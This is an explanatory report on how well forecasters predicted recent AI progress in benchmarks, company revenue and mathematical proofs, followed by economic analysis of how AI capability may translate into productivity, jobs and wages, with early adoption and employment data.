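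Forecasts of smaller milestones are a fairer test, because they can turn out too early or too late. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed that machines might need another ten years to beat the best human players. AlphaGo did so less than two years later. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey in 2023 and judged the researchers' forecasts about right overall. The evidence that forecasters generally underestimate AI is therefore mostly recent.

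### One-year forecasts of test scores

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of that year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
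| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

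The forecast for FrontierMath was very close to the actual score, but many forecasters answered after OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard did so. They had to predict a rise from 24% to about 41%, which is much easier than predicting one from 2%.

The large miss on Cybench had two likely causes. Some forecasters assumed that the test was hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might make their models look dangerous. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They doubted that a model could give much help to people with only basic training.

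Half of these forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, which made them unusually optimistic about the speed of progress. LEAP's panellists, who in late 2025 forecast scores on the hardest problems of a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro, did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

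One five-year forecast came true within weeks, but a reader pointed out under the article that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the best earlier models had solved one each and three between them. With so few problems, two or three more solutions can raise a score a lot. Still, the underestimate fits a pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute had already found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests in a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters in that tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025.

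### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, scored the main groups of forecasters on the previous 18 months of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Advances they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

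Todd's forecasts were bolder than most panellists', but several were still too low. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast that METR's 80% time horizon would be six hours at the end of 2026, about twice what most forecasters expected, and in October that looked about right.

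Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd had also misread how scores rise. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has roughly doubled its odds of solving a problem. Doubling the odds again from 10% gives about 18%, not the 12% expected from adding another two points. People who forecast by adding a few points a year to a low score will therefore guess far too low once it starts to climb.

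Todd chose which forecasts to review and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the ranking of groups is not neutral. But the LEAP forecasts were recorded before the results were known, and they were wrong in the direction Todd describes.

Verdicts on *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in early 2025, have varied with when they were made. In February 2026, according to Observer, its authors judged that progress was running at about two-thirds of the pace they had described, and postponed their likely dates for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. By October, Todd put the pace at 70% to 90%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had not expected for another five months. They now think a company will probably be able to replace its human AI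 researchers at some point in 2027, unless it deliberately slows down. Their verdict relies on METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, and METR would not be surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is near the low end of that range, *AI 2027* could still prove too early.

### Revenue, output and jobs

Forecasters made larger errors on AI companies' revenue than on most of the test scores. The AI Digest forecasters predicted $16 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. They started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but that explains less than half of the error. Their forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times in a year. The same growth from the correct starting point, about $6.4 billion, would have given $22 billion.

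Superforecasters also underestimated AI revenue. Todd reports that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* put the largest company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year is the only one in the review that may prove too high.

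AI use at work also grew faster than forecast, but by a smaller margin. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

By contrast, Todd finds that most forecasters were right about the whole economy, expecting no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The errors came from people who expected upheaval. In the AI Digest survey, some of those who forecast the biggest rise in public concern expected job losses to cause it. Concern rose from about 0.4% to 0.6% of Americans, while the median forecast was 2%.

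The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, said that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures don't fit this pattern, because customers paid far more than even optimists expected. Yet $100 billion a year in revenue is only about a third of 1% of American GDP, so sales can beat every forecast without visibly affecting national output. Someone who was right about GDP in 2026 may have understood why adoption is slow, or may have been right only because the industry was still small.

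### Mathematics

The largest errors were about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. Several groups had forecast when AI would solve another, but they were not all forecasting the same event.

In the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts described a task in which an AI receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and has to "solve one without more input from humans". Respondents gave even odds that AI could do this within 27 years, or by 2050, the longest wait for any of the survey's 39 tasks. According to Todd, by December 2024 the date had become later, at about 2054, while the date for high-level machine intelligence had become earlier, at 2042. Researchers therefore expected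 machines to do every task better than people twelve years before one solved a famous mathematical problem. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because anyone who owned a machine better than every mathematician would surely try it on such problems, but they don't quite contradict each other, since people can't solve these problems on demand either.

LEAP's panellists forecast an easier event. The question required AI only to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In 2025 the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

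In February 2026, eleven professional mathematicians challenged AI companies with problems they had solved but not yet published. One of them, Lauren Williams of Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that AI was, at least for now, not so good at creative leaps or at problems very different from those already solved.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. A group of AI agents found a case in which they do not, and OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step (Smithsonian Magazine, *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, 2026). The agents relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid had developed, according to Quanta Magazine.

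On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers, with Claude. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. OpenAI had proved a weaker version in October. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), that he had never expected to see even that version proved in his lifetime.

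Alpöge had worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In a letter that thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reprints, Alpöge describes choosing the approach and guiding the early work, after which Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The division of labour matters for scoring the forecasts:

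| Forecast | What AI had to do | Forecast date or chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Solve a long-standing problem with no further human input | Even odds by about 2054 | Navier–Stokes probably counts; Riemann does not |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | Solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist | 60% by 2040 | Both results count |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | Solve one independently, with the proof in a peer-reviewed journal | Even odds by December 2035 | Riemann does not count |

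The last row comes from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site that only 17 people had answered. Its forecasters may still be technically right, because journals are slow to publish. The Clay Institute also waits at least two years and requires general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards a prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from a "pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

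AI Impacts' definition of "feasible" makes its respondents' error slightly larger, because a task counts as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it in less than a year if it chose to. If the Navier–Stokes proof meets the definition, the task was already feasible by September 2025, less than a year after researchers had predicted it was three decades away.

The earlier forecasters all thought an early arrival unlikely, but none had ruled it out. If the yearly chance is constant, a median date of 2054, or even odds over 30 years, implies about a 4% chance in the 21 months between the survey and the Navier–Stokes result. On the same assumption, the LEAP experts' 60% by 2040 implies about 6% in the first year. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off".

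One group came closer. In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem (isinlor, 2020, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*). But they were forecasting who would solve it, not when, and those who expected a longer wait had more reason to think the solver would be AI.

Success at easily checked work such as mathematics may not carry over to other jobs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Forecasters who were wrong about the Riemann hypothesis could therefore still be right about jobs such as management and nursing.

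### From one year to twenty

Recent forecasts for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and revenue were all too low, largely because AI progress as a whole sped up after 2024. A forecaster who missed that speedup would have underestimated all four, so the errors are less independent than they look, and a dozen of them are little more informative than two or three.

Comparing forecasts of test scores with the results reveals more about the speed of progress than about how far there is to go. Two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree by decades about human-level AI. Epoch AI points out that this is much of the disagreement between Eli Lifland, who expects human-level AI soon, and Ege Erdil, who does not. Erdil expects progress on tests to be no slower, but he doubts that the tests measure progress towards human-level AI, so a FrontierMath score can't settle their disagreement.

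This helps to explain why short timelines did not help forecasters in the AI Digest survey. Participants who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Since 90% of all participants expected it by 2040, this later group consisted mostly of people who expected it in the 2030s, and the survey barely tested forecasters who expected it as late as 2060. Three named staff of the AI Futures Project, all with short timelines, did well, coming 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but staff could choose whether to be named.

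If Todd's ranking is right, people with short timelines have predicted the events of 2026 better than people with longer ones. But forecasters who underestimate progress over the next year don't always give later dates for AGI. In LEAP, superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than the experts did, yet their median date for AGI is three years earlier.

The question about unsolved mathematics is more informative because it was a long-range forecast, from the same survey that produced the 2042 date for high-level machine intelligence. It shows that a date three decades away in such a survey can be wrong by almost the whole three decades. But the problem here is the reverse of the one in 2016, because a forecast of 2054 can be scored in 2026 only if it was too late. Forecasts that will prove right or too early are still open. For example, in 2023 the same researchers gave even odds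 that a machine could wire a new house within 17 years, and that forecast is still open because the job still requires an electrician.

LEAP's experts implied about a 33% chance of AGI by 2046, or odds of 1 to 2. If errors like the recent ones are twice as likely when AGI arrives by then as when it does not, they raise the odds to even, a 50% chance. If they are only 1.1 times as likely, which is roughly what Erdil's view implies, the chance rises to about 35%. The experts answered in April and May 2026, after the surprises on programming tests but before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, so adjusting their forecast for the programming results would count those results twice.

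## How new capability turns into output and lost jobs

Broadly human-level AI could arrive early and still bring gradual change, because firms may take decades to make full use of a system that can match their staff. Sudden change is possible even if it arrives late, since firms may adopt a much weaker system within a year or two if it does the main task of some occupation well. Economists mostly study how capability affects output and jobs with a task model, which treats a job as a set of tasks and represents which of them machines take over.

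### What happens to a job when AI takes some of its tasks

An accountant might spend half the week preparing tax returns and half advising clients. If AI takes over the returns, the accountant can spend the whole week on advice and serve twice as many clients. The effect on employment depends on how much demand rises as prices fall. If demand doubles, the accountant's firm needs as many accountants as before. If it rises by only 20%, the firm needs 40% fewer (1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6).

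Workers who keep their jobs may earn more, but only until AI can do the whole job. Anthropic's January 2026 report on how people use Claude cites an argument by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that partial automation can raise workers' income because the tasks that still need a person become more valuable.

The number of tasks AI can do is a poor guide to how exposed a job is, because some tasks take much more time than others. Anthropic found people using Claude for only two of the nine tasks of data entry workers, but one of them, reading documents and entering the data, takes up most of their day. Claude covers half of a microbiologist's tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes up most of their time.

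The effect on wages and employment also depends on whether AI takes over the harder or the easier tasks. Technical writers would no longer analyse developments in their field but would still draw sketches, while property managers would no longer keep records but would still negotiate. On one theory that Anthropic considers, wages for technical writers would then fall and employment would rise, because more people could do the remaining work. The reverse would happen to property managers. But Anthropic measured difficulty by years of schooling, so wiring a circuit breaker counts as easy.

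### Acemoglu's estimate and its rivals

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, used the task model that year to estimate AI's effect on the whole American economy. The published version of his paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14%.

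Each of those numbers is the product of two others. Acemoglu treated 19.9% of tasks, weighted by share of GDP, as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of them, which gives 4.6%. Two experiments suggested that AI saves 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about half of 27%. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, give labour's share as 57%, which makes the saving 15.4% and the ten-year gain 0.70%, close to the published result.

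The table applies this formula to other inputs. The labour share is 57% throughout.

| Source of inputs | Tasks exposed | Share of those worth automating | Labour cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Arnon, starting values | 40% | 23% | 25% | 1.3% |
| Aghion and Bunel, central case | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest case | 68% | 80% | 40% | 12.4% |
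| Arnon's exposure, Aghion and Bunel's profitable share, Anthropic's time saving | 40% | 50% | 80% | 9.1% |

The row for Arnon comes from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for a budget-modelling group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon used the same task ratings as Acemoglu but found twice the exposure. The raters had sorted tasks into bands by how much of each task AI could do, and Acemoglu left out the 50% to 90% band. Arnon thinks Acemoglu misread a score of 0.5, which stood for that whole band, as exactly half. Arnon also assumes that savings and adoption grow over time, so the actual projection is a gain of 1.5% by 2035.

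The 23% figure is the most outdated, because it comes from a study of computer vision at the computing costs of the time. Aghion and Bunel calculate that AI would become worthwhile for about half of exposed tasks within ten years if computing gets 22% cheaper each year, and for about 80% if it gets 50% cheaper each year. The actual fall is about 30% a year.

Aghion and Bunel's other inputs also look high. Their 60% exposure figure comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and it includes jobs in which AI would mostly assist. Their 40% saving figure is an average from experiments on programming, writing and customer service, which researchers chose partly because AI was likely to help. The average saving across 60% of the economy would probably be smaller.

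The 80% time saving is based on Claude's own estimates. In November 2025, Anthropic asked Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. The figure leaves out the time people spend checking the answers afterwards. Randomised trials, mostly with older models, found time savings of 14% to 56%, though one found that AI slowed the work.

Anthropic calculated from these time savings that the AI of late 2025, if the whole economy adopted it over ten years, would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and 1.1 points to total factor productivity growth. That would roughly double recent growth. The result depends heavily on how Anthropic treats rare tasks. When it repeated the calculation with a million conversations, it counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, a cut-off that reproduced the earlier 1.8 points. A cut-off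 of 15 would have given about 5 points a year.

Depending on the inputs, the estimated gain therefore ranges from too small to notice to a doubling of productivity growth or more. The evidence since 2024 favours larger inputs than Acemoglu's. Digital Today reported in May 2026 that his view had changed little in two years, because studies had yet to show a clear effect on employment or layoffs. The lack of a clear effect is evidence of how much firms have used AI so far, but weaker evidence of how many tasks they will eventually find worth using it for.

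A larger limitation is that the formula adds up cost savings on existing tasks, which is accurate only when the changes are small. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this omits the most important ways AI could raise productivity, above all its effect on research. It argues that this effect could double productivity growth even if AI only made research more reliant on computing. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, so they call their estimate a lower bound. None of these calculations describes an economy in which machines can do nearly all cognitive work.

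### Bottlenecks

The work AI cannot do limits how much AI can raise output. Suppose a product needs equal hours of design and assembly, in fixed proportions, and AI makes design instantaneous. Output per worker doubles, because everyone can now work on assembly, but better design software cannot raise it further. The limit loosens as AI does more of the work. If AI takes over 90% of the hours, output per worker can rise tenfold, and at 99% it can rise a hundredfold.

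Tasks are seldom combined in fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, tasks are complements, and the slowest ones hold back the rest. Anthropic's January report applied this to the 1.8-point gain. With an elasticity of 0.5 between the tasks within each job, the gain fell to 0.7–0.9 points a year, or 0.6–0.8 after also allowing for tasks at which Claude fails. With an elasticity of 1.5 and no allowance for failure, it rose to 2.2–2.6 points, because workers could shift towards whatever AI does best.

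Bottlenecks can also appear when AI makes workers better at certain tasks without automating any. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, find that overall productivity is especially sensitive to tasks that few people are left doing.

The same thing happens between industries. A string quartet needs four players, as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has risen with everyone else's, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. William Baumol called this the cost disease. As machines make some things cheaper, spending shifts towards things machines cannot improve, so the fast-improving industries become a smaller part of the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to AI and conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

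Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the American private sector would have had essentially no growth in total factor productivity through 2023. Most of the benefit of automating a task comes some time after the switch. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves almost nothing at first. The savings grow later because machines have improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people.

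When Jones and Tonetti project this process forward, growth accelerates for at least 75 years and eventually exceeds 5% a year. But output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, about two years' worth of ordinary growth, and 19% higher in 2060. They warn that the numbers will change, since they had ChatGPT estimate how many tasks each industry had automated in the past. They also calibrated their model on past automation, so the 4% would be a poor guide if AI learned to do most office work within ten years, a pace with no precedent in their data.

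### Reorganisation, and AI as a normal technology

Aghion and Bunel's central case is a total gain of 6.8%. This would add over 2 percentage points a year to growth if firms took three years to realise it, 0.7 points if they took ten, and 0.2 points if they took thirty.

Electricity is the usual example of a technology that was slow to raise productivity. Aghion and Bunel explain that early factories drove all their machines from one central rotating shaft, so owners had to place similar machines side by side. Replacing the steam engine with an electric one changed little. The gains came in the 1910s, about thirty years after the invention, when small motors let owners put each machine where the work required and adopt assembly lines. In Europe, productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in the 1920s.

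Aghion and Bunel expect AI's gains to begin in the next few years, thirty years after machine learning became prominent in the 1990s. Counting thirty years from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would instead put the start of those gains in the early 2050s. The thirty-year lag is therefore of little use for forecasting, because the predicted date depends on which starting point the forecaster chooses.

Productivity may appear to fall at first, because firms pay for new software, training and reorganisation years before these raise output. Economists call this pattern the J-curve. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford told Fortune (2026) that American data suggested a move from this investment phase to a "harvest phase". Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, doubts that AI alone started the recent rise in productivity growth, because the rise began while investment in AI was still small.

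The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make these delays part of a general argument that AI is a normal technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that before a new capability can affect the economy, someone must build a product, organisations must change how they work, and both must comply with regulation. Each step limits how fast the process can go, so a faster model does not shorten it much. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that this also applies to AI that improves itself, because the limits lie mostly outside the AI system. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects transformative effects to take decades.

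This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and banks, where a person has to answer for mistakes, but weaker as a prediction for every industry. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that a criminal can misuse AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. A new company does not have to wait either. It needs customers and perhaps a licence, but it has no old way of working to change and no staff to retrain, and it can take business from established firms before they finish reorganising.

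### What could shorten the delay

Electrification required new motors and often new buildings, whereas AI reaches offices through computers and internet connections they already have, and a company can start using a better model the day it is released. Arnon found that by the end of a new technology's first decade, 40% to 50% of workers typically use it at work, and early figures for generative AI were somewhat ahead of that pace. However, these figures don't measure how much work has changed. A worker who only asks a chatbot to polish an email counts as a user, just as factory owners who only replaced their steam engines with electric motors had adopted electricity.

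AI can also do some of the work of adopting AI. Much of what slows adoption in a company is cognitive work, such as connecting old databases, writing down procedures that staff know only from habit, and training people. Broadly human-level AI could, by definition, do nearly all of this. Its adoption would therefore probably be faster than the history of electricity or early computers suggests. But AI still could not change a law or persuade patients to trust it, and new power stations would take years to build.

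Finally, automated research could speed up development of the technology that firms are adopting, and perhaps growth in general. In a small pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. The two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%, when asked to assume that AI could outperform people on month-long research projects. But they still disagreed about the consequences. The experts gave at least an 18% chance to each of several extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%, and a gap remained when both groups assumed a tripling.

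### The argument for explosive growth

Some economists think AI could make growth many times faster than it has ever been. Davidson, in another 2021 report, called growth in world output of more than 30% a year "explosive". Today, better technology makes an economy richer, but a richer economy does not produce many more researchers, because population doesn't grow in step with GDP. If machines could do research, an economy could spend its extra income on more of them, and their discoveries would raise income again.

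A simplified calculation shows when this feedback accelerates. Suppose AI does all research, and technology improves by 1% for every 3% increase in research effort, since ideas get harder to find. Suppose machines account for 40% of production, roughly capital's share today. Once firms reinvest their higher income in more machines, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.7%. The extra output funds 1.7% more research, which improves technology by another 0.6%. Each round is smaller than the last, so the process fades.

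If machines account for 80% of production, the same 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%/(1 − 0.8), or 5%. Research also rises by 5%, which improves technology by 1.7%. Each round is bigger than the last, so growth keeps accelerating. With these numbers, this happens when machines account for more than two-thirds of production.

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this kind in 2023 and found that growth could accelerate without limit if AI automates both production and research, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They acknowledge that regulation, physical limits or difficulty controlling AI could prevent it.

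AI that matches people only at cognitive work would not meet the condition of replacing labour broadly, because people would still have to build the data centres and power stations. Research also has physical steps. Aghion and Bunel note that AI can propose millions of new materials, but laboratories then have to make and test them.

A more basic objection is that the calculation above holds the machines' share of production fixed. If tasks are complements, then as machines make something cheaper, its share of spending falls, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Machines might then do 95% of tasks and still account for less than two-thirds of production by value, in which case the feedback fades.

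Jones and Tonetti simulated two paths for automation. In one, machines eventually do everything, labour's share of income falls to zero and growth becomes explosive. In the other, people keep a few tasks permanently, and labour's share rises to 100% because those tasks limit total output. Output per person is nearly the same in both for the first 75 years. So even if the explosive-growth models are right about the distant future, they may be of little help with a twenty-year budget unless automation moves much faster than it has in the past.

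### How narrow AI could disrupt an occupation suddenly

An occupation can change quickly even while AI improves steadily, because employers decide based on whether AI is cheaper than a person. Suppose a clerk processes a document for $4, and AI does it for $16, including the cost of correcting its errors. If the AI cost halves every year, it falls to $4 after two years and $2 after three, so every employer first gains a reason to switch during the third year.

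This example requires only that one task take up most of the job, as with data entry, so it could happen without general intelligence. Job losses can also come before growth, because an employer who switches to AI when it costs the same as the clerk saves nothing at first, while the clerk loses the job immediately.

The damage could be hard to see in national figures. About 6% of American jobs are lost in a usual quarter. If an occupation with 1% of jobs disappeared over two years, that would add an average of 0.125% of all jobs to each quarter's losses, an increase of about a fiftieth.

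Radiology shows that the switch does not always happen. Claude does well at a radiologist's two most time-consuming tasks, interpreting images and writing reports, yet the occupation has survived, contrary to Hinton's forecast. A sudden loss of jobs is more likely where employers can legally let a machine work alone and customers don't want much more of the product when it gets cheaper.

### Early or late capability, slow or fast adoption

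The table combines the two questions. "Early" means that broadly human-level AI arrives within twenty years. Adoption is slow if firms take decades to make full use of what AI can do, and fast if they take a few years.

| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Early capability | **Growth:** perhaps a point a year faster. **Employment:** falls mainly through reduced hiring. **Wages:** rise for people who do what AI can't yet do in practice. | **Growth:** could exceed post-war rates, up to the limits set by physical work. **Employment:** office jobs disappear faster than people can retrain. **Wages:** fall for most cognitive work. |
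| Late capability | **Growth:** close to its old trend. **Employment:** losses are within normal turnover. **Wages:** roughly follow productivity. | **Growth:** rises in bursts. **Employment:** some occupations collapse while the total holds up. **Wages:** fall in those occupations. |

Wages are hardest to predict if AI capability arrives early and adoption is fast. An employer will not pay a person $50 an hour for work that AI does equally well for $5, so the cost of running AI limits pay for that work. Electricians and nurses might earn more, since their work would be the bottleneck, but displaced office workers would compete for the jobs that need little training. Karger and colleagues cite a model by Korinek in which productivity grows by over 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income.

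If machines soon become able to do most office work but employers adopt them slowly, the economy could look ordinary for another ten years. Steady growth and low unemployment in those years would show that adoption had been slow so far, but employers could still speed it up later.

If adoption is fast but human-level AI comes late, governments have longer to prepare for it but less time to respond to each narrow system that comes first. The 2016 White House forecast combined a late date with gradual, task-by-task automation. Even if the late date proves correct, most data entry clerks could still lose their jobs within two years.

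## What adoption, employment and productivity data show so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists now have about four years of data on how firms and workers respond to capable AI that is cheap and easy to get. The data show how quickly people have adopted existing, weaker systems, but they can't determine what broadly human-level AI would do to the economy.

### How many firms and workers use AI

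The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of firms. It covers 1.2 million businesses and sends questions to 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In December 2026, Fortune reported from the bureau's figures that about a quarter of American businesses use AI. Averaged over the six surveys to October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49.

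In September 2025 the figure for the largest firms was about 13%, but the bureau was then asking whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, which also covers work such as bookkeeping. Much of the apparent tripling may therefore come from the change in wording, though use has risen steadily under the new question.

Gallup surveys employees instead. Gallup is the source for the August 2026 results. *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, both by Kemp, report the earlier ones.

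| American employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% |

The share of employees who use AI every day rose by six percentage points in a year. One year of data isn't enough to tell whether the share will keep rising by six points a year, reaching half by 2032, or keep growing by 60% a year, reaching half by early 2029.

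More than half of workers use AI but only a quarter of firms do, mainly because the Census Bureau counts every firm equally, regardless of size. If nine firms have 5 employees each, a tenth has 155, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI, but that firm employs 78% of the workers. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, 18% of firms used AI and those firms employed 32% of workers.

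The surveys' questions differ too. The bureau asks about the past two weeks, while Gallup's broadest category can include someone who used a chatbot just twice, months ago. Some employees also use AI without their employer's involvement. In February, 50% of Gallup's respondents used AI, but 41% said their organisation had adopted it.

Other surveys get higher figures because they sample different firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of people who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses, who are probably more ambitious than most owners. Only 15% of them had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

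For economic planning, the share of work that involves AI matters more than the share of people who have tried it. The best available figure is the 5.7% of work tasks that Todd reported for the end of 2025. A model built by the consulting firm Accenture and Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School suggests that AI can already automate or assist with 41% of tasks, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026). If both numbers are roughly right, people were using AI for about a seventh of the work it could help with. Employment could therefore change a great deal even if AI made no further progress.

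### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure, or how much of the work language models could affect, and divided the ranking into fifths.

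The data show no widespread job losses. Total employment at the firms studied grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. The more exposed occupations therefore employed 19% fewer young people than if they had matched the growth in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

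The better-known figure of 13%, from the 2025 version, is a regression estimate that adjusts for changes affecting whole firms, while the 19% compares totals. Measured by totals, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. It widened by about 5.6 points a year before then and about 4.4 points a year afterwards. AI agents became much better at programming in late 2025, yet the gap did not start to widen faster. Firms may need more than a few months to change how they recruit.

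The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, while dismissals and resignations did not rise. It is widest in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks rather than to help with them. This pattern is the best evidence that AI is at least partly responsible, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it.

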